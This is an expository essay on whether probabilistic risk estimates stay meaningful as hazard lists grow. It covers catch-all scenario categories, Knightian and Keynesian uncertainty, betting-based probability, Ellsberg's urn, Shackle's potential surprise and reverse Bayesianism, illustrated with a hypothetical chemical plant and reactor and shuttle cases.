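# Whether probabilistic risk estimates mean anything when the list of hazards keeps growing

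## Risk estimates and the hazard lists behind them

A probabilistic risk estimate is a numerical estimate of the chance that an activity will cause a stated harm within a stated time, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a particular reactor's core melts. Regulators and engineers use these estimates to compare designs, decide where to spend a safety budget, and check that a plant or spacecraft stays under a permitted risk limit. Many of the estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the accidents they can think of, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and combine the results.

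A risk estimate covers only the hazards on its list. It omits accidents that nobody thought of and accidents that somebody thought of but left out. Engineers keep finding new ways for old systems to fail, and new systems bring new failures, so an estimate that looked thorough ten years ago may look incomplete today. An estimate can still serve one purpose even if it fails another, so some critics are too quick to infer that the numbers are worthless. But the problem they raise is real, and it helps to see where in the calculation it arises.

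A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a leaking valve. A scenario is a specific chain of events that leads from a hazard to harm. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it depends on whether one travels by rowboat or by liner.

### Building the number

That example comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which defines risk through three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each set of answers is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the set of all the triplets. This definition is still in use. NASA's risk management handbook (2025) characterises risk by the same triplets, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a time horizon, because without one a probability of 1 in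 10,000 could refer to a year or to a century.

An imaginary plant will release poison if its cooling stops. The main pump fails about once in a hundred years. When it does, the backup fails to start one time in a hundred, and when both are down, the operators fail to restore cooling in time one time in four. Multiplying these figures gives the chance of a release as 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 2.5 in 100,000 a year. Analysts draw such a chain as an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. If they lack good records for a branch, they can use a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of broken parts that would cause it. The multiplication is right only if each figure takes the earlier failures into account. For example, one in a hundred is far too low for the backup when a flood disables both pumps.

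Suppose the analysts find two more scenarios, with probabilities of 1 and 0.5 in 100,000. The listed total is then 4 in 100,000 a year. If the scenarios are independent, the exact chance that at least one occurs is one minus the product of the chances that each does not, the formula in NASA's handbook. With probabilities this small, the exact figure differs from the sum by less than one in a billion. Counting the same accident under two scenarios causes a larger error than adding the probabilities does, so Kaplan and Garrick require categories that exclude one another.

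Adding probabilities makes sense here because all three scenarios end in the same harm. Where harms differ, a common practice is to multiply each probability by its consequence and add the products, as *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) does to define the total risk of a system. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it treats a rare catastrophe as equal to a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. A limit such as "no more than 1 in 10,000 a year for a release this bad or worse" applies to one point on the curve, and the argument below concerns limits of this form.

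### The line for everything else

In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, which used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk from nuclear power plants. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the team had limited data on an accident that had never happened, but the study's executive summary presented very low probabilities with great assurance. In the dispute that followed, some critics argued, in Kaplan and Garrick's later paraphrase, that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so however careful the work, the danger lies in the scenarios left off, and no result deserves trust.

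They conceded the point about the method and changed the method. To the *N* scenarios on the list they added one more category, "other", which by definition contains every scenario not listed elsewhere. The set is now logically complete, and the worry about things nobody has thought of becomes a request for a probability. Such an entry is a catch-all, and formal theories of belief have their own versions of it. With *u* for the probability of the unlisted remainder, the total is

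total = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ + *u*

If the plant's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, that is 10 in 100,000, and the listed scenarios add up to 4 in 100,000. The plant is therefore under the limit only if *u*, the risk from unlisted scenarios, is below 6 in 100,000, which is 1.5 times the listed total. The work behind the listed total doesn't directly show whether *u* is that low, because *u* could be 20 in 100,000 even if the pump data were perfect.

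In practice, people often compare the calculated risk with the permitted risk and go no further. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett object that policies on space systems, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons have traditionally allowed this, although space programmes routinely hold reserves for cost and mass. They argue that leaving no safety margin between the two risk figures amounts to assuming that the missing risks are small compared with the known ones.

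Published standards differ on how complete a list of hazards has to be. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, asked for all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones", which leaves open what makes a scenario important. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), the outside committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, had already proposed an answer in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They judged completeness in the mathematical sense "conceptually impossible" and asked instead for reasonable assurance that only small contributions were missing. They considered an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, call a set of scenarios comprehensive once the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the judgment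 of whether the system is safe.

These two standards can disagree. In the example, an omitted scenario that doubled the total from 4 to 8 would be significant by Lewis and colleagues' standard, yet the plant would still meet the limit of 10. If the listed scenarios had summed to 9, an omission slightly larger than 1 would put the plant over the limit but would not count as significant under the factor-of-two rule. Tosoni and colleagues' standard looks better for checking a limit, although it means that the same list can be complete enough for a lax limit but not for a strict one.

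Kaplan and Garrick propose estimating *u* from the fact that no scenario in the "other" category has occurred in all the years that all the plants have run. They would apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, as one would with a pump's operating record. But if such a scenario had occurred, analysts would have added it to the list, and the category would again have no recorded occurrences. The count is therefore zero by construction, even in an industry where an unlisted scenario occurs every year. It would be more informative to count how often events have forced analysts to add a scenario to the list.

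### What the list leaves out

Many of the omissions from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) are deliberate. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which is NRC guidance for nuclear plants, distinguishes these known omissions from contributors to risk that nobody has recognised. Analysts may lack a method for modelling an effect, such as the influence of a company's organisation on safety. They may also think a contribution negligible, or run out of money before they can model it. For known omissions, the guidance recommends an intentionally pessimistic calculation to show that even the worst plausible figure would not matter. Analysts cannot do this for contributors nobody has recognised, so the guidance relies on other means, such as safety margins.

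An unknown unknown is a possibility that the people making an assessment have not thought of, while an underappreciated risk is a hazard they knew about but gave far too low a probability or dropped as negligible. Benjamin and colleagues class the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003 as underappreciated risks, although both can look like unknown unknowns. Before the accidents, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well.

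If the analysts left out an underappreciated risk, it is part of *u*. If they listed it at a hundredth of its true probability, one of the *p*'s is too low. That possibility is a second weak point in the worked example, because the allowance of 6 assumes that the 4 is right.

Two further terms describe problems with the probability itself. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which no well-founded probability is available, as opposed to measurable risk. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel similarly distinguish uncertainties that analysts can treat through probabilities from those they cannot, and they include doubt about the structure of the model among the latter. Deep uncertainty is a broader idea, and it can apply even to a hazard that is on everybody's list. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts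 or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

### Discovered hazards and created hazards

A hazard list can grow because analysts discover an existing hazard or because a new one arises. Both add a line to the list, but only a new hazard raises the true total. A discovery moves probability out of *u* and on to the list. The true total stays the same, or falls if people act on what they have learned.

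The difference matters most for learning from experience. One of Kaplan and Garrick's everyday cases, a hole in the road around a corner, shows why, although they used it to argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a driver has taken that corner fifty times without trouble. If there had been a hole all along that caught one trip in ten, the chance of fifty clean trips would have been 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one percent. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against such a hole, but weak evidence against one that catches one trip in a thousand, since fifty clean trips would then be likely anyway. Still, every trip tested the road as it is now, and more trips would test it better.

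The other case happened in Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. He might have opened that mailbox safely every day for ten years. That record is equally probable whether or not somebody put a snake in the mailbox last night, so he can't learn from it whether one is there this morning. He can use it to estimate how often people put snakes in his mailbox, which would help if the rate were steady, but the rate isn't steady for a man who has just made an enemy.

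NASA's handbook similarly distinguishes hostile acts from ordinary failures. Ordinary failures start at random with a fairly stable frequency, so their past frequency is a guide. The likelihood of an attack shifts with political and other conditions. The handbook advises analysts to assume that a credible attack takes place and to estimate the chance that it causes harm. That estimate measures how good the defences are, but calculating a yearly risk would also require the probability of an attack.

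Real cases can mix the two kinds of growth. Foam strikes were an old danger for the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA then stopped using Freon when applying foam to the tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive, and the number of debris strikes on the orbiter unexpectedly rose. Earlier flights had tested the old foam, so counting them as evidence about the new foam would have been the mailbox mistake. Similarly, years of operation count as evidence about Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category only if its contents have stayed much the same.

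### Four tests for a meaningful number

Whether a risk estimate "means anything" is at least four questions, and a number can pass on some and fail on others.

It should be clear what a risk estimate is an estimate of. Kaplan and Garrick define "probability" with a lottery in which someone draws a coupon blind from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence one has in drawing 632 or less, and one can have the same degree of confidence about an event that will happen once or never. The list of scenarios is harder to define. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) admitted that different methods yield different sets of scenarios for the same problem, which is awkward when the set is part of the definition of risk. One solution is to state the conditions behind the estimate. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), a paper on steering autonomous vessels,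 defines a description of risk as the combination of the hazardous events the analyst chose, the levels of severity, the probabilities, and the background knowledge behind them. By that standard, "4 in 100,000 a year from these three scenarios" is well defined. It is less clear that a figure for *u* is, because it refers to events that nobody can describe.

The number should also respond to evidence. Ten more years of pump records should change the estimate for the pump by an amount that reflects how much ten years can show. An estimate that would have been the same whatever happened fails this test, and an estimate of *u* based on the guaranteed clean record of the "other" category nearly fails it.

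Rough accuracy is a separate requirement, and how rough depends on the use. In the worked example, the conclusion holds as long as the true total is no more than two and a half times the calculated one. The Reactor Safety Study shows how hard it is to establish even rough accuracy for rare accidents. Lewis and colleagues spent a year studying it and could not say whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low, though they were certain that it understated its own margin of error. Some of its faults raised the figure, such as giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, while others lowered it, such as a poor treatment of failures with a common cause. Omissions always lower the figure, but there are other sources of error, and errors in opposite directions may partly cancel, though nobody had shown that they did.

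The last test is whether the number improves decisions, and on this the same committee was much more favorable. It called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, though one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a very low probability of a core melt. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and the committee complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Such findings can be useful even when *u* is poorly known. If the pump chain accounts for 2.5 of the listed 4, a better backup pump is probably worth buying, whatever the unlisted hazards are. Not knowing *u* matters more when the estimate is compared with a limit. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) warns against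 taking an estimate at face value and comparing it with a threshold to decide whether a system is safe.

Kaplan and Garrick defended incomplete numbers more generally. They argued that the alternatives to building reactors also need risk analyses, which will be incomplete too, so incompleteness cannot favour one option over another. This works only if the unlisted risks are about equal, and there is little reason to expect that. Benjamin and colleagues note that the shuttle's builders had removed most of the unknowns before the first flight because much of the technology was mature and extensively tested. A design without that history is likely to have a larger unlisted risk, so an old plant with a listed total of 5 in 100,000 may well be safer than a new one with a listed total of 4 in 100,000.

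## Whether every uncertainty can be given a probability

Checking the imaginary plant against its limit requires a number for *u*, the yearly chance of a release from causes that nobody listed. Kaplan and Garrick assumed that such a number exists and considered only how to estimate it. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes would probably have objected. In 1921 each published a book arguing, for different reasons, that people often have no numerical probability for the things they are unsure about.

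### Uncertainty without numbers

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why real firms make profits that perfect competition would remove. He thought economists had missed the answer because they used "risk" for two different things. He kept the word for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. An insurer can't tell which house will burn down, but with ten thousand similar houses it can predict the total well enough to charge each owner a fixed premium. Knight therefore wrote that a measurable risk is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form a group of similar instances, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The launch of a new kind of product is an example.

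Knight also conceded that when only a single case is at stake, it makes "no difference for conduct" whether one can measure the uncertainty. The person expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then feels about it as about any other odds. Knight thus accepted that people can produce numbers for unique events, but denied that anyone can check those numbers against a group of cases or use a group to cancel out the luck.

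Keynes went further and thought that only some probabilities have numerical values. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a paper on the history of this dispute, explains that his *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) treats a probability as the degree of belief in a conclusion that the evidence makes rational. Some probabilities without numerical values can still be ranked. For example, a thunderstorm lowers a walker's chance of getting home alive, though not by any definite amount. Keynes argued that others cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and it is arbitrary whether one takes an umbrella. He compared probability with similarity. A red book in morocco leather has the same leather as a blue morocco book and the same colour as a red calfskin book, and there may be no answer to which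 of the two it resembles more.

Keynes (1937) argued in *The General Theory of Employment* that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about some matters, such as the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that because people have to act, they behave as if they had a list of possible gains and losses, each with its own probability.

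The economists John Kay and Mervyn King later revived this position in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. A SUERF note, also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, traces the idea to Keynes's 1937 article. Kay had already used the term in a passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *Just suppose we could say I don't know* (2012). He observed that in 1941, twenty years after Keynes's *Treatise*, Britain was fighting for its existence. A forecaster in 1921 who gave odds on 1941 interest rates would also have needed odds on that war.

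### Reading probabilities off bets

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out the standard reply to Keynes and Knight. They held that a probability is a particular person's degree of belief, and that one can measure it by offering bets.

One way to measure an engineer's probability for an event is to ask her the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If she says $30, her probability is 0.3. De Finetti applied this method to any kind of event, from a coin toss to the score of a football match. If she can name a price for every event, then none belongs in Knight's second category, uncertainty that can't be measured.

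The sure-loss argument explains why she shouldn't name prices at random. Suppose she prices a ticket that pays $100 if a valve leaks this year at $30, and a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't at $80. A bookmaker sells her both for $110. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses $10 whether or not the valve leaks. If her prices had been $30 and $60, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $90 and collected $100. She avoids a sure loss only when the two prices add up to $100. Similar bets on more events give the other rules of probability. For example, if two accidents can't both happen, her price for a ticket that pays if either happens must equal the sum of her prices for separate tickets on each. De Finetti called prices that avoid a sure loss coherent, and coherent prices follow the ordinary rules of probability.

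In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the argument from bets to choices in general. He set out axioms for a person's preferences among possible acts. He proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if she assigned one probability to each event and one numerical value to each outcome, and then chose the act with the highest expected value. Many economists concluded that Savage had made Knight's distinction redundant.

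But coherence requires only that a person's prices be consistent with each other. One engineer can set *u* at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 10, and as long as each adjusts her other prices to fit, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either of them. The betting method defines the number as somebody's price but does not show whether it is roughly right. De Finetti accepted this, and opened his main treatise by declaring that probability does not exist, meaning that it exists only in people's minds.

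There is also some doubt about whether prices measure beliefs at all. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* cites research on real insurance decisions. Experimenters found that premiums are higher when the probability of a loss is vague, and actuaries in surveys began with the expected loss and then raised the price to allow for the vagueness. Such a price combines a belief with a dislike of not knowing, and an observer who sees only the price can't separate them. The paper uses this research to answer defenders of the betting method, who argued that any event can have a probability if Lloyd's of London could price insurance against the capture of the Loch Ness Monster, as it was supposedly ready to do.

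### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961) used this dislike to challenge Savage directly in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. She draws one ball without looking. She chooses first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
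|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If a player prefers A to B because she thinks she is more likely to win, she must think red is more likely than black. If she prefers D to C for the same reason, she must think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow". Both options include yellow, so she must think black is more likely than red, which contradicts the belief implied by her first choice.

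Savage's defenders can say that she has made a mistake. Within each pair of bets, yellow pays the same whichever bet she takes, so it seems that yellow shouldn't affect her choice. That is a good argument, and some people change their minds when they hear it. Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people would not want to. The betting method ignores whether the player knows her chance of winning. She knows it is 1 in 3 with A and 2 in 3 with D, but with B it could be anything from 0 to 2 in 3, and with C anything from 1 in 3 to certainty.

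A set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, can describe her beliefs in place of a single one. Every member of the set gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. The expected winnings are then $33 for A and $67 for D under every member of the set, but range from $0 to $67 for B and from $33 to $100 for C. Somebody who gives extra weight to the low end of each range will choose A and D, and her choices are not confused.

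She doesn't expose herself to a sure loss either. Suppose another player has looked into a similar urn for a moment and puts the probability of black somewhere between 20% and 50%. He will pay up to $20 for a $100 ticket on black and sell one for $50 or more, but he declines to bet at prices in between. For a ticket on "not black", he will pay up to $50 and sell for $80 or more. A bookmaker who sells him both tickets gets at most $70 and pays out $100. One who buys both from him pays at least $130 and collects $100. The engineer with the valve needed a single price only because the rules obliged her to take either side of the bet at that price. Without that rule, the sure-loss argument supports coherent ranges as well as it does coherent numbers.

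De Finetti was less strict about this than his reputation suggests. In 1962 he wrote a long essay with Savage that discussed interval probabilities. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* shows that he thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty was relevant when people can reasonably disagree about how likely an event is. By that standard, *u* is a very good candidate for uncertainty.

### Bets on hazards nobody has described

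Ellsberg's player at least knows which colours are in the urn, and Savage acknowledged that his theory needs knowledge of this kind. He meant it for "small worlds", problems in which a person can list beforehand every state of affairs that matters and what each act would lead to in each of them. He thought nobody could fully plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, describes a small world as one in which the analyst assumes that the unknown outcomes are negligible. An analyst who compares only the listed total of 4 in 100,000 with the plant's limit makes the same assumption. Savage's theory cannot justify that assumption, because the theory depends on it.

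Most of the examples that Keynes and Kay chose are easier to bet on than an unlisted hazard. A bet on the price of copper in twenty years is easy to write and will be easy to settle. There may be little evidence for setting the odds, but it is clear what event they refer to. A bet on an unlisted hazard is hard even to write. In 1930 nobody could have written a bet that paid out if the new refrigerants thinned the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of that possibility. They could have written one that paid out if the refrigerants "turned out to do serious harm", but the parties could then have spent years in court disputing what counted as serious.

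The difficulty also appears in modern probability theory, which starts with a set of possible outcomes and a collection of events, each of which is a group of those outcomes. A probability assigns a number to every event in the collection and to nothing else. In the usual model of a die, "an even number" has probability one half, but "the die rolls down a drain" has no probability, not even zero, because the model doesn't include that event.

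Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, apply this to nuclear plants. They let the collection of events that engineers know about grow as failures come to light, and argue that nobody can quantify the probability of an event that depends on an undiscovered way of failing. Their example is a reactor at the South Texas Project that shut down unexpectedly in December 1995. Three of its 57 control rods stopped less than three inches above the bottom of the core, although the rods had passed their usual test before the reactor went to full power. Engineers eventually traced the fault to fuel assemblies that had become liable to buckle after exposure to radiation, a problem nobody had known about in reactors of that type. The design had enough safety margin that the incomplete drop did no harm.

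However, the impossibility claim goes further than the mathematics supports. Nobody knows today how tomorrow's coin toss will land, but the result still has a probability today. An event needs to be in the model, but a coarse description of it is enough. The collection of events has to include every combination made with "and", "or" and "not". So if it contains "a rod stops short" and "a rod stops short for a listed reason", it also contains "a rod stops short for some other reason". Before 1995 analysts could not have named this kind of buckling, but they could have estimated how often rods stop short for any reason. Wortman and Kee themselves note that the failures in a quantitative risk assessment are collections of one or more failure modes, "including any unexpected ones".

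Their argument is more convincing as a warning about the source of the coarse event's probability. The rules of probability always allow an entry for "some other reason" and require only that its size be consistent with the other entries. If the old records come from rods in a different fuel design, they may be a poor guide to the new one.

### Shackle's residual hypothesis

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle, writing from the late 1940s onward, agreed that a list of possibilities needs a line for everything else, which he called the residual hypothesis. But he thought it an "insidious fallacy" to think that adding this line solves the problem for someone who uses probabilities.

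Probabilities over a complete set of possibilities must add up to one. An analyst who includes a residual for unlisted possibilities must set aside some probability for it, and the right amount depends on how much she doesn't know. As Derbyshire reconstructs the argument, she has no way to find that out. If she sets aside too little and a new possibility emerges, she has to take probability from those already on her list, even if she has learned nothing new about them. A dangerous scenario could then get less attention because the list got longer.

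She is also likely to set aside too little. When people estimate their chance of being late tomorrow, they tend to give a lower figure than the sum of their estimates for individual causes, such as oversleeping, heavy traffic or meeting a friend on the way. Psychologists call this catch-all underestimation bias. A bookmaker could exploit it. Suppose each ticket pays $100, and someone values tickets on three causes of lateness at $10, $15 and $5, but a ticket on being late for any reason at only $20. The bookmaker sells her the first three for $30 in total and buys the general one from her for $20. If she is on time, or late for exactly one of the listed reasons, she loses $10. If she is late only for an unlisted reason, she loses $110.

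Shackle's objection is weaker for rare accidents than for most of the economic decisions he had in mind. In the plant example, over 99.9% of the probability is assigned to a year with no release. If engineers discover a new scenario with a chance of 3 in 100,000, they can subtract that from the no-release probability, or from *u*, and leave the pump chain at 2.5 in 100,000. The objection is stronger when somebody divides nearly all the probability among a few rival futures, such as which technology will dominate an industry in thirty years. In both cases, there is still the further problem of how to revise the figures.

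Shackle proposed replacing probabilities with a measure of disbelief whose values need not add up to one. His decision-maker imagines each outcome and considers how surprised she would be if it happened, given how she sees the world now. She scores this potential surprise from 0, for an outcome that nothing seems to prevent, to 10, for one that seems impossible. Any number of rival outcomes can score 0, and so can the residual, because judging one outcome perfectly possible doesn't make the others less possible. When a new scenario emerges from the residual, the analyst gives it its own score and leaves the other scores unchanged, unless she has learned something that affects them.

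She chooses between two courses of action by looking at the gain and the loss that stand out most to her in each, given both their size and their potential surprise. Derbyshire gives the example of a $5,000 investment. The loss that stands out is $10,000, with a potential surprise of about 3, and the gain is $25,000, with a potential surprise of about 4. She compares this pair with the pairs for other investments and chooses the investment whose balance of gain and loss appeals to her most.

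Potential surprise works well with a growing list of hazards, but regulators can't use it to check a risk limit. On Shackle's scale, "one or the other happens" is as surprising as the less surprising of the two, so a thousand separate ways to release poison, each with a score of 6, have a combined score of 6, the same as one of them alone. That difference matters a great deal to a safety regulator. The scores also aren't tied to frequencies, and Shackle gave no rule for how much ten years of records without a pump failure should raise the score for one.

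Potential surprise may work better for finding hazards than for measuring them. Derbyshire reports a scenario exercise in which people gave less extreme answers when asked for "extreme, yet still probable" values than when asked for surprising ones. This suggests that the word "probable" can narrow what people are willing to imagine, though the exercise did not directly test Shackle's theory. Derbyshire does not propose that potential surprise replace risk analysis.

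Shackle also distrusted fixed lists because decisions create new possibilities and destroy old ones. Derbyshire gives the example of banks that find ways around a new regulation, so that the risk it addressed reappears elsewhere in a different form. In such cases the hazard list grows because somebody acted on the previous list. A catch-all that was about right before the regulation may be wrong afterward.

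### Betting on the catch-all

A follower of de Finetti can accept much of this and still ask for a price on the event "something not on this list happens", since a carefully worded bet can cover it. Suppose the plant's analysts give a referee a sealed copy of their scenarios, and a ticket pays $1 million if the plant releases poison next year through a chain of events that matches none of them. Nobody has to describe the cause in advance, because the referee only has to recognise a release and compare it with the list.

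The bet works because everyone knows what a release is. The cause is unknown but the harm is known, and most engineering limits are on known harms. For an unknown kind of harm, as with the refrigerants, the parties would have to rely on a vague word such as "serious", and the price would depend partly on how they expected the referee to interpret it. Even at the plant, experts would disagree about which scenarios were already listed. If a flood disables both pumps, one expert may call it the listed pump chain and another a new scenario. *u* therefore depends partly on how finely the analysts describe the listed scenarios, and they need to settle that before anyone names a price.

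Knight's own book contains some support for assigning *u* a number. He thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when grouped, and that almost any shared feature will do for the grouping. Accidents with different causes can be grouped because they all surprised the analysts, so a count of them could serve as a rough starting point for *u*. But Knight also allowed for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly call them errors of judgment, and a count of past surprises is a poor guide to those.

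The other Bayesian answer is that a choice implies a judgment about the probability, even if the person choosing declines to give a number. Suppose an extra barrier costing $600,000 a year would stop every unlisted release at the plant, and such a release would cost $10 billion. If the operator cares only about expected cost, the barrier is worth buying when *u* is above 6 in 100,000. An operator who says "we simply do not know" and doesn't buy it has acted as if *u* were below that figure. Keynes admitted that people who have to act behave as if they had the probabilities.

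But declining the barrier is consistent with any value of *u* from zero to 6 in 100,000, so the choice commits the operator only to a range. Over several choices, there may be no single value that fits them all, as in Ellsberg's urn. An operator can also act as if *u* were low without having any reason to believe that it is.

A range can be enough to check a limit. Suppose an engineer would pay up to $20 for the $1 million ticket and would sell it for $200 or more. Her range for *u* is then 2 to 20 in 100,000, and adding the listed 4 gives a total between 6 and 24. The limit is 10, so her beliefs don't settle whether the plant meets it, and giving a single figure for *u*, such as 5, would hide that. If her prices had been $10 and $50, the total would be between 5 and 9. The plant would then meet the limit at every point in her range, and nobody would need a more exact number from her, though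 they would still need to ask what evidence she had for the $50.

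## Revising probabilities when new possibilities come to light

Suppose the engineer at the imaginary plant has settled on a figure for *u*, and a colleague then points out a hazard neither had considered. Cleaning fluid left in a storage tank could react with the contents and burst the tank, releasing poison even while the cooling works perfectly. The engineer now needs a probability for this event, and may have to change the old figures to make room for it. Philosophers and economists call recognising a possibility one had not considered before "awareness growth". Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022) that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

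### What Bayesian updating leaves out

The standard rule for responding to evidence is conditionalisation. Somebody who learns that *A* is true should replace her probability for any claim *B* with the probability she already gave *B* on the assumption that *A* is true:

new P(*B*) = old P(*B* given *A*) = old P(*A* and *B*) / old P(*A*)

Suppose investigators looking for the cause of a release assign probabilities of 1/2 to the pumps, 1/4 to a corroded pipe and 1/4 to sabotage. If they rule out sabotage, they scale the other two up to 2/3 and 1/3. This way of updating never adds a possibility to the list. A possibility that starts at zero also stays there whatever the evidence, because updating only multiplies the starting probability by some factor.

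A possibility outside the model, such as the die rolling down a drain, has no prior probability to revise, not even zero. As Schipper (2025) explains in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen and would happily bet all her wealth against it, while someone who is unaware of the event has no opinion about whether it will happen.

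*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) observes that in the Bayesian framework the set of possibilities only shrinks as information arrives, while in history it often grows. In one of the paper's examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but it hadn't occurred to them that one could lead to the other.

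Awareness can also grow when someone recalls a hazard they already knew about. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without further research or reflection. By that definition, an analyst who knows that rivers flood but doesn't think of it while drawing an event tree is unaware of floods. This seems right for risk assessment, since the total omits floods whether the analyst overlooked them or never knew about them.

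### New alternatives and new distinctions

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways for awareness to grow. In expansion, a person recognises a new alternative incompatible with all those she had considered. If the engineer's list of causes contained only the pumps and a corroded pipe, adding the bursting tank is an expansion. In refinement, a person recognises a new distinction within the old possibilities. The engineer might learn that the backup pump's seals come from two suppliers, and that one supplier's seals harden in storage. "The backup fails to start" then divides into failures with hardened seals and failures with sound ones.

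A catch-all blurs this distinction. If the list already had a line for "any other cause", that line included the tank, and discovering the tank only divides the line in two. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in a person's capacity to tell possibilities apart. On this view, orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth without amendment. Steele and Stefánsson disagree because they doubt that everyone has a catch-all in mind to refine.

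### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is that the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities should stay the same when new ones appear. For any two old possibilities *A* and *B* that exclude each other and have positive probability,

old P(*A*) / old P(*B*) = new P(*A*) / new P(*B*)

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Suppose the engineer would rather bet on the pumps than on the pipe as the cause of the next release. She then learns about the tank, and both bets pay the same amount if the tank is the cause. Karni and Vierø assume that she should still prefer the bet on the pumps, since the discovery affects both bets equally. They prove that if she also follows the usual axioms of expected utility, the ratios between her old probabilities stay the same. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because the rule runs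 Bayesian updating backward. If she later rules out the tank, conditionalisation returns her to the probabilities she had before she heard of it.

Schipper illustrates the rule with an urn. A player gives probability 1/2 to drawing a red ball, 1/4 to a blue one and 1/4 to a new colour, and then draws a green ball. The same numbers can describe the cause of the plant's next release, with the pumps at 1/2, the pipe at 1/4 and a catch-all at 1/4. When the engineer recognises the tank as a possible cause, she separates it from the catch-all. The table shows three ways to do this.

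| Cause of the next release | Before | Small tank risk | Large tank risk | Larger share for new causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Pipe | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Tank | part of the catch-all | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/5 |
| Still unlisted | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

The pumps remain twice as likely as the pipe in every column, so all three revisions keep the ratio between the named hazards. The last column breaks the rule only if the catch-all counts as an old possibility, whose ratio to the others must also stay the same. If it does count, the probabilities of the tank and the remaining unlisted causes must add up to 1/4, but the tank's probability can be anything from 0 to 1/4.

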